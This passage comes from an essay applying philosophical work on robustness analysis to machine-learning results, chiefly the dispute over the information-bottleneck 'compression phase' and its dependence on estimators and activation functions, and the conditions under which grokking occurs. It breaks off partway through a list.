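Houkes and Vaesen report in *Robust!* that Woodward doubts inferential robustness confirms anything unless researchers have tried every possible set of assumptions, which they never can. In Woodward's view, its main use is to expose hidden assumptions that otherwise different analyses share. For example, Nanda's two measures of a growing circuit both rely on the finished circuit's frequencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the two thermometers.

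Lehtinen points out in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that an experimental result is itself empirical evidence, and that repeating an experiment can be informative. Deriving the same result again from the same assumptions is not. Training a small network with a new seed gives a new observation if the network is an example of the kind of system being studied, but if it is a substitute for a language model, a hundred more seeds show only more precisely how the small network behaves.

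### Shared assumptions and leftover idealisations

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, not confirm them. One reason is that some idealisations always remain. Their example is Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Horn checked that the result did not depend on assuming that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but did not check the model's other false assumptions, any of which could have produced the result. The other reason is that models are rarely independent. Modellers choose assumptions that let them prove the theorem that interests them, and they often share a mathematical framework that may itself produce the agreement.

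In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) reply by distinguishing substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism and have to be reasonably realistic, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. In geographical economics, for instance, industries cluster when transport is cheap, sellers have market power and large-scale production is efficient. Some models make the cost of transport proportional to distance, while others treat goods as icebergs that partly melt on the way. Both are false in detail, but they share the realistic assumption that sending goods further costs more. If there is no prior reason to think that the two falsehoods distort the result in the same way, they are independent enough.

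Kuorikoski and colleagues say that some idealisations will always remain, because only reality itself has none. A model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant still represents gravity. Confidence in a result grows by degrees as different people test different assumptions. They also doubt that modellers are as biased as the objection suggests, because modellers have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile.

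This is a good answer to the claim that robustness analysis is worthless, but Kuorikoski and colleagues concede a lot. They accept that agreement among models is no reason to believe a result when nothing supports the assumptions, and that no amount of robustness analysis would help a field that never questioned its core assumptions.

For neural networks, it matters which assumptions the toy models share. Nearly all toy networks learn by gradient descent, which is harmless because language models do too. But language models do not train by heavily repeating a small training set, so if every toy network that shows an effect was trained that way, their agreement does not rule out repetition as the cause. Picking toy networks because they show an effect clearly is also close to the selection that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova worry about.

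Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni's first definition of independence required that deriving a result with one tractability assumption not change anyone's expectation of deriving it with another. Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that it obviously does, since both derivations contain the same core. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts the objection but denies that the benefits of robustness depend on the definition. Each derivation can still raise confidence a little, although high confidence requires dealing with every false assumption.

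### Choosing the family of models

Researchers must choose which models to compare before they can check whether the models agree. Houkes and Vaesen think this choice often affects the conclusion more than the comparison does. If researchers start with a family of models they already find credible, agreement within the family cannot make it more credible. If they explore without restrictions, they avoid relying on how credible a family already seems, but a shared result may only reflect which models they happened to examine.

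In their example, researchers have applied equations like Lotka and Volterra's to technologies, treating new products as species that compete with old ones. Simulations for a range of growth rates and strengths of competition showed that under strong competition products disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. Suppose someone then observes mobile phone models disappearing quickly. It would be a mistake to conclude that competition caused this, because all the simulations assumed competition from the start, and other models of how technologies spread explain it through people imitating one another or old products wearing out.

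This counts against one of Weisberg's suggestions. Weisberg thinks that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the common structure, the real system very likely contains it too. But a set of models can be varied in many ways and still leave out the actual cause. Houkes and Vaesen therefore add a restriction to the robust theorem:

*For all systems that this family of models represents, other things equal, if [common structure] is present, then [robust property] will follow.*

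Critics also object that some results may not reveal a common structure across models. When modellers change only the numbers in an equation, they usually learn that an effect occurs within some interval of parameter values. Much of what researchers know about toy networks has this form, for example that an effect appears at some dropout rates and not at others. Reporting such a result as an interval is more accurate than turning it into a claim about a mechanism.

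The two sides disagree most clearly about models built in entirely different ways. For example, the Volterra principle can also be derived from computer simulations of individual animals that follow behavioural rules and move around in space. Kuorikoski and colleagues think these simulations are about as independent of the other models as one can get, since they need quite different tractability assumptions. Houkes and Vaesen think that once models no longer share even their basic mathematics, their agreement cannot support the models or the result. The first view seems more convincing here, because the simulations still contain the same biological mechanism, which makes the models a family. Houkes and Vaesen's objection is stronger when models share only the result.

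### Moving evidence to the shared core

Even if agreement among models is not itself evidence, it might affect how strongly existing evidence supports a conclusion. Lehtinen (2016) develops this idea with climate models in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*. A climate model contains a core assumption, that greenhouse gases trap heat, and many auxiliary assumptions about things like clouds and sea ice. A model may correctly reproduce past temperatures, wrongly predict that Arctic sea ice melts slowly, and predict future warming, which nobody can check directly yet. The success with past temperatures supports the warming prediction only if the same parts of the model produce both results, and the failure with sea ice counts against that prediction only if the faulty part also helps produce it.

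Comparing models can help to settle this. Suppose a second model has the same core but different auxiliary assumptions, and it gives the same past temperatures and the same future warming. Neither result then requires the auxiliary assumptions that differ, so it becomes more likely that both depend on the core. The old temperature records now support the prediction of warming more strongly without any new data, which is called indirect confirmation. But if one set of assumptions produced the past temperatures and a completely different set produced the future warming, the records would not support the prediction. And if the prediction depended on the same assumptions as the wrong result for sea ice, showing this would count against the prediction.

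Lehtinen's more recent paper turns the idea into two rules. When modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed for it. When they derive the result without a given assumption, they should become less confident that the assumption is needed, and can rule this out within that family of models. The rules make a difference only if at least one of the discarded assumptions was in real doubt. This resembles Jonah Schupbach's view that diverse evidence works by ruling out rival explanations, although Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this view has limits when applied to models.

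An example with invented numbers shows how much agreement among models can raise confidence. Suppose that exactly one of five assumptions produces a result, and that a modeller gives the core assumption a 0.6 probability of being the one and each of four auxiliary assumptions 0.1. Deriving the result without the first auxiliary assumption raises the core's probability to 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. Ruling out two more raises it to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. If every model contains the fourth, the probability stays at 0.86 however many models agree. If the modeller had initially given the first auxiliary assumption only 0.001, ruling it out would have changed almost nothing. Lehtinen similarly claims only that robustness raises confidence, not that it makes confidence high.

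McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that whether a set of assumptions implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen replies that modellers are not perfect reasoners. This seems right, since the Volterra principle can still surprise people who know the predator-prey equations. But learning what assumptions imply is different from learning that they are true, and Lehtinen agrees that learning what they imply is not empirical confirmation unless there is already evidence for some part of the model.

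Removing the core assumption can be as informative as keeping it and changing everything else. Without the added greenhouse gases, climate models cannot reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. If they could, the case for the core assumption would be weaker. Miller and colleagues found grokking's late jump in methods without neurons, which by Lehtinen's second rule should likewise lower confidence that it requires a circuit.

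### A robust theorem about network training

A theorem about training would need every part of the general form, including the family of models it applies to. It would also have to state how researchers measure the robust property, which matters less for the predator-prey equations because ρ can be calculated exactly. Its "if" clause should mention only things that someone could check in a large model. For grokking, the property is clear enough, but researchers have proposed different structures to explain it, so the "if" clause is still in dispute.

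The order in which linear networks learn patterns is closer to a complete example. Suppose a larger network follows the two-weight network's equation, du/dt = 2u(s − u), separately for two patterns, one of strength s = 2 and one of strength s = 1. If the product of weights, u, starts at 0.01 for both patterns, it reaches half its final value at time 1.3 for the stronger pattern and 2.3 for the weaker one.

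Removing the multiplication of weights tests whether it is responsible for the order. A network with a single weight for each pattern follows du/dt = s − u, and both patterns then reach the halfway point at time 0.69 (approximately), so neither comes first. Changing the starting value tests whether the order is stable. If both products start at 0.4, the stronger pattern gets halfway at 0.35 and the weaker one at 0.20, so the order reverses. For these two strengths, the stronger pattern comes first only if the starting value is below about 0.29.

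The theorem would then read roughly as follows:

*For linear networks that learn by gradient descent with very small steps on squared error, other things equal, if the output depends on the product of the weights in successive layers, and the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data and are small compared with their strengths, then stronger patterns reach half their final value before weaker ones.*

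Language models are outside this family because they contain nonlinear functions and learn to predict words with a different loss function. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's comparison with a small tanh network was a first, tentative attempt to widen the family. To apply a wider version to a language model, researchers would have to define what counts as a pattern in text, decide how to measure its strength, and check that the model's starting weights are small enough relative to that strength. They would also have to show that attention, normalization and the order of the training data don't override the effect. Until then, researchers can use the theorem to decide what to look for in a language model's training, but it is not evidence that the model learns in that order.

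## The compression phase and its dependence on activation function and estimator

A theorem about training has to specify the method of measurement, because two methods can give opposite results for the same network. The dispute over the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, an attempt to explain why neural networks generalize, is an example. The theory's main experimental support came from a tiny tanh network whose layers seemed to lose information about their inputs late in training. When other researchers changed the activation function or the estimator (the procedure for approximating a quantity from samples), the loss of information disappeared in some experiments and came back in others.

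### Mutual information and the information plane

The entropy of a random quantity T measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of each possible value t. The roll of a fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information between T and another quantity X is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

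The last term is the uncertainty about T that remains after learning X. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount of information that T provides about X. If X is the roll of the die and T records only whether the roll is odd, T has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing X removes all of that uncertainty. T therefore contains 1 of the 3 bits in X.

Now suppose the task is to predict a label Y, and Y is also whether the roll is odd. T has then kept everything useful and dropped the other 2 bits. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, analyzed deep networks as systems that ideally do the same in every layer. The ideal layer makes the following quantity as small as possible:

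I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

β sets the weight of each bit of information about the label. With β = 2, recording the whole roll scores 3 − 2 = 1, recording nothing scores 0, and recording only whether the roll is odd scores 1 − 2 = −1, the best of the three because lower is better.

The information plane plots I(X; T) on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is a point on the plane, and the point moves as training changes the weights. When it moves up, the layer is gaining information about the label, which researchers call fitting. When it moves left, the layer is losing information about the input, which they call compression.

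### Three claims from a 12-bit task

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed these points through training. Their task had 12 binary inputs, which gives 4,096 possible patterns, and the network had to sort the patterns into two classes. It had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. They repeated the training from 50 random initializations and drew three conclusions:

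1. Training has two phases, a short fitting phase and a much longer compression phase.
2. Compression is the reason that deep networks generalize well.
3. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches give gradients that point in similar directions. Once the error is low, the gradients differ between batches by more than the size of the average gradient, and the weights begin to move randomly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the first stage drift and the second diffusion. They argued that diffusion makes the weights as random as they can be while the error stays low, and that this removes any information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label.

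They noted that larger problems still needed checking, but the idea spread quickly. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of the experiments that followed, reports that their paper had more than 700 citations by 2020 without having passed peer review.

### The same code with a different activation function

The best-known challenge came from Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reran the original code and found the same two phases, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, they trained the network first, then divided the range up to the largest output it had produced at any point into 100 equal bins. The estimated information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

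To check whether the small network, the artificial task or the bins were responsible, the team trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They used a kernel density estimator, which calculates how much information about the input would survive if a fixed amount of random noise were added to each output. The tanh network compressed again, but the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, whose neurons had an S-shaped activation function. The MNIST result comes from a single training run for each network because the analysis required a lot of computation. On the original 12-bit task, they averaged over 50 runs, and an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring outputs showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU networks as the kernel estimator.

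Two other activation functions fitted the pattern. Softsign, which levels off at both ends like tanh but more gently, produced modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none.

Three estimators agreed, but all three respond to the absolute size of the outputs, because each one either treats differences below a fixed size as lost or scores widely spread outputs as more informative. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the measurement is robust, since a change in output size could still explain the result.

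### What thirty bins do to one neuron

A tanh neuron with a nonzero weight gives a different output for every input, so its exact output determines the input. When the input is continuous, the true mutual information is therefore infinite throughout training. The 12-bit task has only 4,096 inputs, so a layer can contain at most 12 bits of information about the input, and it contains all 12 if no two inputs produce exactly the same outputs. In both cases, the finite estimate that rises and falls during training comes from binning the outputs.

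Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this with a single neuron. Its input X is a random number from a standard bell curve, its output is tanh(wX), and T is the bin that the output falls into. The input determines the bin, so H(T | X) is zero and the estimated information is just the entropy of the bins:

I(X; T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ = Φ(atanh(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(atanh(bᵢ)/w)

Here pᵢ is the probability of bin i, bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are its edges, atanh is the inverse of tanh, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z.

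With a weight of 0.1, the outputs stay close to zero and the four middle bins contain 82% of them. With a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. With a weight of 10, the neuron is saturated, meaning that most outputs are so close to −1 or 1 that the two end bins contain 87% of them. For still larger weights, the bin an output falls in indicates little more than whether the input was positive, which is 1 bit of information. With a ReLU neuron, half of the outputs always land in the bin that contains zero, but the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

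| Weight | Estimated bits, tanh with 30 equal bins | Estimated bits, ReLU with bins of the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The weights of a tanh network normally grow during training. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute only linear functions and has to enlarge its weights to learn anything more complicated. As it does so, its neurons move down the tanh column of the table. The experiments support a theorem of roughly this form:

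*For small tanh networks that start with small weights, other things equal, if training enlarges the weights until many neurons saturate, then the information about the input, as estimated with equal bins on the neurons' outputs, first rises and then falls.*

This is much narrower than the claim that deep networks compress their inputs, because it applies only to one activation function, one estimator and initial weights that meet a certain condition.

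The choice of bins matters as much as the choice of activation function. Saxe and colleagues kept the same tanh network but spaced the bins evenly along each neuron's input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near output values of −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, most layers of both the tanh and the ReLU network stayed at 12 bits. The exceptions were the smallest layers near the output at the very end of training, where tanh saturated so strongly that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

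The rising ReLU curve is therefore no better a measurement than the falling tanh curve, because both track how the outputs spread over bins that the network itself does not use. Whether a difference between outputs is too small to matter depends on the next layer, which weakens the defense that a good measure should ignore tiny differences because such differences are useless in practice. For example, the linear networks f(x) = 10 · (1 · x) and f(x) = 1 · (10 · x), where the brackets contain the hidden neuron's output, compute the same function and so generalize identically. But if we imagine noise of variance 1 on the hidden neuron, and the inputs also have variance 1, the information for a first weight w is ½ log₂(1 + w²), which is 0.5 bits for the first network and 3.3 bits for the second.

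### Generalization and random batches

An estimate with no direct meaning could still be useful if it predicted which networks generalize. Saxe and colleagues tested this with linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly under an assumed level of noise. One network generalized well and another overfitted badly, learning its training examples at the expense of new ones, but neither compressed. When they trained the original tanh network on only 30% of the data, it compressed substantially but still overfitted somewhat. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization, at least as these methods measure it. These counterexamples don't rule out the weaker claim that compression helps on average, since the experiments didn't survey typical networks.

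To test the third claim, Saxe and colleagues replaced random batches with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step and has no randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from drift to diffusion also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress. The team found a gap in the original argument too. Weights that are as random as possible vary a lot between training runs, but this variation does not show how much information a layer retains about its input within any one run. They concluded that "none of these claims hold true in the general case".

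Part of the intuition behind the theory still holds. If some inputs are pure noise, a network has to ignore them to generalize well. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, the network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole increased. The fall happened while the network was fitting the data, so it did not need a separate compression phase.

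The original authors kept to their account. In slides for a September 2018 tutorial, Tishby (2018) still attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent converging to a maximally random distribution of weights. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a 2018 version of the paper that repeats the claim of two distinct phases. The full-batch experiment is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism, because compression occurred without random batches, the supposed cause. Random batches might still cause some compression in other networks.

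### Adaptive estimators and noisy networks

Geiger's review describes a 2019 study in which Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues adjusted the bins for every layer at every stage of training, instead of keeping them fixed, so that each bin held an equal share of the layer's outputs. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on the random initial weights, and there was no compression on average. In some runs the information fell before it rose, and in others it only rose or did not change. When the researchers added weight decay, ReLU networks did compress, possibly because many neurons became inactive.

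Equal-share bins remove the effect of saturation on a single neuron. The one-neuron tanh model would fill all 30 bins equally at any weight, so the estimate would stay at 4.9 bits instead of rising and falling as it does with equal-width bins. Any compression that remains in a full layer must therefore come from how its neurons vary together. This makes the ReLU finding more interesting than a repeat of the tanh result, although Geiger considers it particularly difficult to interpret because the bins are narrowest where the outputs crowd together.

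Another remedy is to change the network. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, whose work Geiger also reviews, added random noise to the output of every neuron, so that the noise was part of the computation and the true information was finite. Saturation does lose information in such a network, because the noise hides small differences between outputs near 1 from the next layer. The information sometimes rose and fell several times during training, which is hard to describe as two phases. It was low when the outputs for different examples formed tight clusters, and outputs for examples of the same class moved closer together as training went on. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal during training (roughly, unable to stretch or squash their inputs) prevented the compression in tanh networks.

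Geiger extends this geometric reading to most of the literature. An estimate based on bins falls when more examples share a bin, which can happen because the spread of the outputs shrinks or because they form clusters. Kernel estimates depend on the distances between outputs, so they fall for the same reasons. On this account, compression in the information plane is usually a real change in how a layer's outputs are arranged that researchers have misnamed. Saturation encourages clustering and weight decay encourages shrinking, which would explain why both tend to produce this compression.

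Of the 20 studies in the review, five found no compression and nine had mixed results. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalization, including one by Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi on infinitely wide networks. Saxe and colleagues found compression on MNIST with tanh but not ReLU in a network whose last three hidden layers had 20 neurons each. Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues used a different kernel-based estimator on nearly the same architecture and found compression with both activation functions. Geiger argues that such results don't contradict each other, because the two papers' charts show different quantities "despite identical axis labelling".

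Layer width can also distort the estimates. A layer cannot recover information that the previous layer lost, yet in one study a two-neuron layer had a lower estimate than the wider layer after it. With 30 bins per neuron, two neurons have only 900 possible patterns, which limits the estimate to 9.8 bits whatever the network has learned. Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for a related problem with width.

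Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence for the theory in *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*. They trained each layer directly on the bottleneck objective and froze it before training the next, without using the ordinary classification loss. The finished networks were about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way, so the objective is good enough to train a network. This doesn't show that ordinary training follows the objective, and according to Geiger, the same team saw compression in ordinary training only with weight decay.

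Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Wide layers and convolutional layers (the standard kind for images) often keep nearly all the information that distinguishes one example from another, yet networks built from them perform extremely well.

### Binary networks, where the information is finite

In a binary network, every hidden neuron outputs either 0 or 1, so a layer of ten neurons has 1,024 possible output patterns. The layer's information about the input equals the entropy of these patterns, which is at most 10 bits and can be estimated without binning. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used such networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* to revisit the original questions without the problem of infinite information.

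The number of examples remains a difficulty. A researcher who estimates entropy by counting patterns in N examples can never get more than log₂ N bits, even if the true entropy is much higher. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this on random binary data of known entropy. With 1,000 examples, the estimate began to fall short at seven or eight neurons and levelled off at about 10 bits. They calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to ten neurons, and that the roughly 800 examples held back from the 12-bit task are enough for only seven. Some earlier studies that seemed to avoid the problem of infinite information did not meet this standard. One used at most 60,000 images to analyze binary layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. Another gave each neuron 256 possible outputs, and even a layer of eight such neurons would require around 10³⁵ examples.

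Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each on the 12-bit task and three standard image datasets. They measured compression as the share of a layer's peak information lost by the last 50 passes through the training data. Some compression occurred in every group of experiments, and in a large majority the loss was at least 25%. In one MNIST network, a ten-neuron layer ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. It had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, apparently one for each digit.

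This is the best evidence so far that small networks can lose information in the strict sense, but it supports the two-phase story less well. In the runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information is highest after the first pass through the data, so there is no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights in a binary network already produce varied patterns of zeros and ones, whereas small weights in a tanh network produce outputs near zero, which fill only a few bins. If so, binning also produced part of the rise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw at the start of training. The measure of compression is also loose, because it counts any final value below the peak, even if the information is rising again at the end.

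The correlation between compression and generalization changed sign across architectures. Among MNIST networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, the rank correlation between information and accuracy was −0.76 for one architecture, so more compressed networks tended to be more accurate. It was +0.78 for an architecture with a narrow layer in the middle, where more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. On images of clothing, the correlation for another narrow architecture was +0.86. A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail or because it fails to learn the task, and a single measure of compression doesn't distinguish between the two. Weight decay could also have affected information and accuracy separately, so the correlations don't directly test causation in either direction. They do show that compression alone is not enough to infer better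 generalization.

These networks are very small, and Nothnagel and Geiger could measure only the narrowest layers. They say that more sophisticated estimators still would not give reliable values for modern networks with the usual amounts of data.

### Two phases in language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, April 2026) reported the two phases at a much larger scale, using saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both input and output rose early in training. Roughly when the loss began to level off, information about the input started to fall slowly, while information about the output stayed high. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path.

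The team used an estimator that is cheap enough for models of this size. It rescales each of a layer's internal vectors to the same length and compares it with 100 random directions. The vector is then shared out among the directions, with most of it going to the closest ones. Averaging over all vectors gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy is H(Z). Doing the same for only the vectors at positions where the token is x gives H(Z | X = x). The information about the input is then

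I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) · H(Z | X = x)

and the team averages it over all the layers. Information about the output uses the token that follows instead. In other versions of the analysis, X and Y are sequences of two, three or four tokens.

Because the estimator uses only directions, weights that only lengthen the vectors cannot change the result. For a single neuron, a direction is a plus or minus sign, so a version with hard bins would give the one-neuron tanh model 1 bit at every weight. The simplest form of Saxe's explanation therefore doesn't apply. But changes in vector length might still matter to the model, and this estimator would miss them. The team defends ignoring length by citing work in which the length of word vectors mostly reflected how common a word was.

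The estimator also measures something different from what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured. Their X was the whole input, whereas here X is one token or a few, and the internal vector at a position also depends on the words before it. A layer can therefore become less informative about the current token because it is adding information about the context. This reading fits Conklin and colleagues' comparison of finished models, in which models with a smaller share of their information about single tokens and a larger share about combinations of two to four tokens did better on benchmarks. It is reasonable to say that the model forgets the token, but the measurement does not establish that it retains less about the whole text.

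The team's description of the models as approaching optimal compression also needs qualification. They could not compute the true optimum for large vocabularies, so they used the straight line where information about the output equals information about the input. No layer can cross that line when X is the full input, but when X is only the current token, a vector can contain information about the next token that came from earlier words, so it is not guaranteed to stay below the line. They measure optimality by the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z), which can rise even when both quantities fall, as they did for longer token sequences.

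Smaller models were less consistent. The OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase, then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the line. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, another open model, behaved similarly. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress its data well. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed two phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. They note that Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so the larger Pythia model may not have trained for long enough. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They could test it by training models of one size on different amounts of data.

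The pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text. But all of these checks used the same estimator. Given the history of the tanh network, it would be worth trying an estimator with different assumptions, such as one that keeps vector lengths. Conklin and colleagues explain that older binning methods need too much memory for large models, but a comparison on a few layers of a small model might be feasible.

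These results partly support the first of the 2017 claims. Several language models go through two phases under one measure, and that measure is not sensitive to the growth in output size that produced the effect in the tanh network. But some small networks and some language models do not go through both phases, so it is still wrong to claim that deep networks in general do.

The evidence for the second claim is correlational. Across 47 open models, the ratio that measures optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. It predicted performance on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on following instructions. This is evidence that the measure tracks something useful, but it does not establish that compression causes better performance. The models also differ in their data and training methods, and better training could improve both compression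 and performance. Testing causation would require an experiment that changes the amount of compression and keeps the rest of the training fixed.

The same paper reports a higher correlation, 0.76, for what it calls preference information, the degree to which a model's internal vectors differ between answers that people preferred and answers they rejected. Conklin and colleagues describe this as a measure of how aligned the representations are with human preferences. Using it as evidence that a model is safe would be a mistake, because a model can represent the difference between good and bad answers and still give bad ones, and the study's benchmarks test ability, not safe behavior.

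Conklin and colleagues did not test the third claim, that random batches cause the compression. To test it, researchers would need to train copies of a language model with different amounts of randomness, for example by changing the batch size, and see whether the second phase changed.

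## Delayed generalization and its dependence on initialization and weight decay

Many teams have reproduced grokking, and it does not have the measurement problem that complicates the dispute over compression. But it appears only under certain conditions, and researchers disagree about which are essential. Most of the candidates are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the size of the initial weights, the strength of weight decay and the number of training examples.

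The original experiments already showed how strongly delayed generalization depends on the training setup. For their best-known run, on division modulo 97, Power and colleagues used no weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed to generalize, relative to most other changes they tried. When networks trained on 25 to 30% of all possible problems in that task, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies that time by five to eight. The learning rate also had to stay within a roughly tenfold range. On one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the problems.

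Any account of grokking has to explain why Nanda's transformer, trained on 30% of its problems, never generalized without some form of regularization, while Power's network, trained on 50%, generalized without weight decay.

### Larger starting weights

Liu and colleagues looked for the explanation in the norm of the weights, which is the length of the vector made up of all the weights. They trained the network with the norm fixed at each of a series of values and plotted the training and test losses against the norm. With small datasets, the training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above a certain point. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its lowest point at some norm w_c.

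Suppose a network starts with a norm w₀ that is well above w_c. It soon finds nearby weights that fit the training examples, and the gradient then almost vanishes. Weight decay of strength γ continues to shrink the norm exponentially, so the network reaches w_c after a time of roughly

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With Nanda's settings, the norm takes about 690 steps to halve. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes 6,900. Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay across about two orders of magnitude in Nanda's transformer, although some seeds consistently took longer than others.

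This account suggests that overly large starting weights could produce grokking on ordinary data. The team trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits instead of the usual 60,000 and multiplied its starting weights by a constant. The network fitted the training images quickly and improved on the test images much later. A network trained on film reviews, with starting weights six times the standard size, overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize only after about 1,000, though the improvement was less sharp. A network that predicted a property of molecules showed the delay with starting weights three times the standard size. Neither of these last two networks showed the delay at the standard size.

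The reverse experiment also worked. When the team started Nanda's transformer with slightly smaller weights and kept their norm constant, training and test accuracy rose almost together. They attribute the dramatic jump in test accuracy in the original examples to the task. In modular addition, replacing a bad internal representation with a good one raises test accuracy from chance to 100%, whereas on MNIST the gain is only from roughly 95% to 100%.

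These experiments show that the size of the starting weights can cause a delay, but not that the norm itself is what matters. Many networks, including simple ReLU networks, are homogeneous, so multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This leaves the network's chosen answer unchanged, so any classifier that such a network can represent at one norm is also available at every other. The norm therefore cannot explain generalization by limiting what the network can express, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, so the explanation has to involve how training moves the weights.

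### Lazy and rich training

A lazy network, whose weights barely move, behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the output for input x. In this approximation, the gradients are fixed features and training only adjusts how to combine them, whereas in rich training the features also change.

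An experimenter can control laziness by multiplying the output by a scale α, after subtracting the starting output so that the network begins at zero:

F(x) = α · (f(w, x) − f(w₀, x))

For example, in the two-weight linear network a · w · x, both weights might start at 1. Training F to output 1 when x is 1 then requires raising a · w from 1 to 1 + 1/α. Each weight grows by 41% when α is 1 but by only 0.5% when α is 100, which hardly changes the features.

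*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily, with its starting features almost unchanged, and later learns better features. The simplest example in the paper is a two-layer network that has to learn the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. Its activation function is h + ½εh², so when ε is small, the starting features contain very little of the quadratic pattern the task requires. A purely lazy network needs on the order of D²/(2ε) examples to generalize, which is 10,000 for D = 100 and ε = 0.5, while a network that learns features needs a number that grows only in proportion to D. Between these two amounts of data, the network can fit its training set lazily without generalizing, and then generalize once its features improve. Kumar and colleagues saw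 this happen when they split the test loss into parts. The loss first rose because the network was fitting a linear function, then fell after one or two thousand passes through the data, as the weights lined up with the hidden combination.

On this account, large starting weights matter because they make training lazy. To test that, Kumar and colleagues changed α without changing the starting weights. Grokking gradually disappeared on MNIST, in Nanda's transformer, and in a network that Liu's team had made to grok by doubling its weights. For a two-layer network, the degree of laziness depended on α times the square of the weight scale, so doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as quadrupling α.

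They also produced a counterexample to explanations that rely on shrinking weights. A two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the problems, using plain gradient descent on squared error and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased. Grokking therefore does not always require weight decay or a falling norm.

Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for the delay:

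- The network's starting features suit the task badly.
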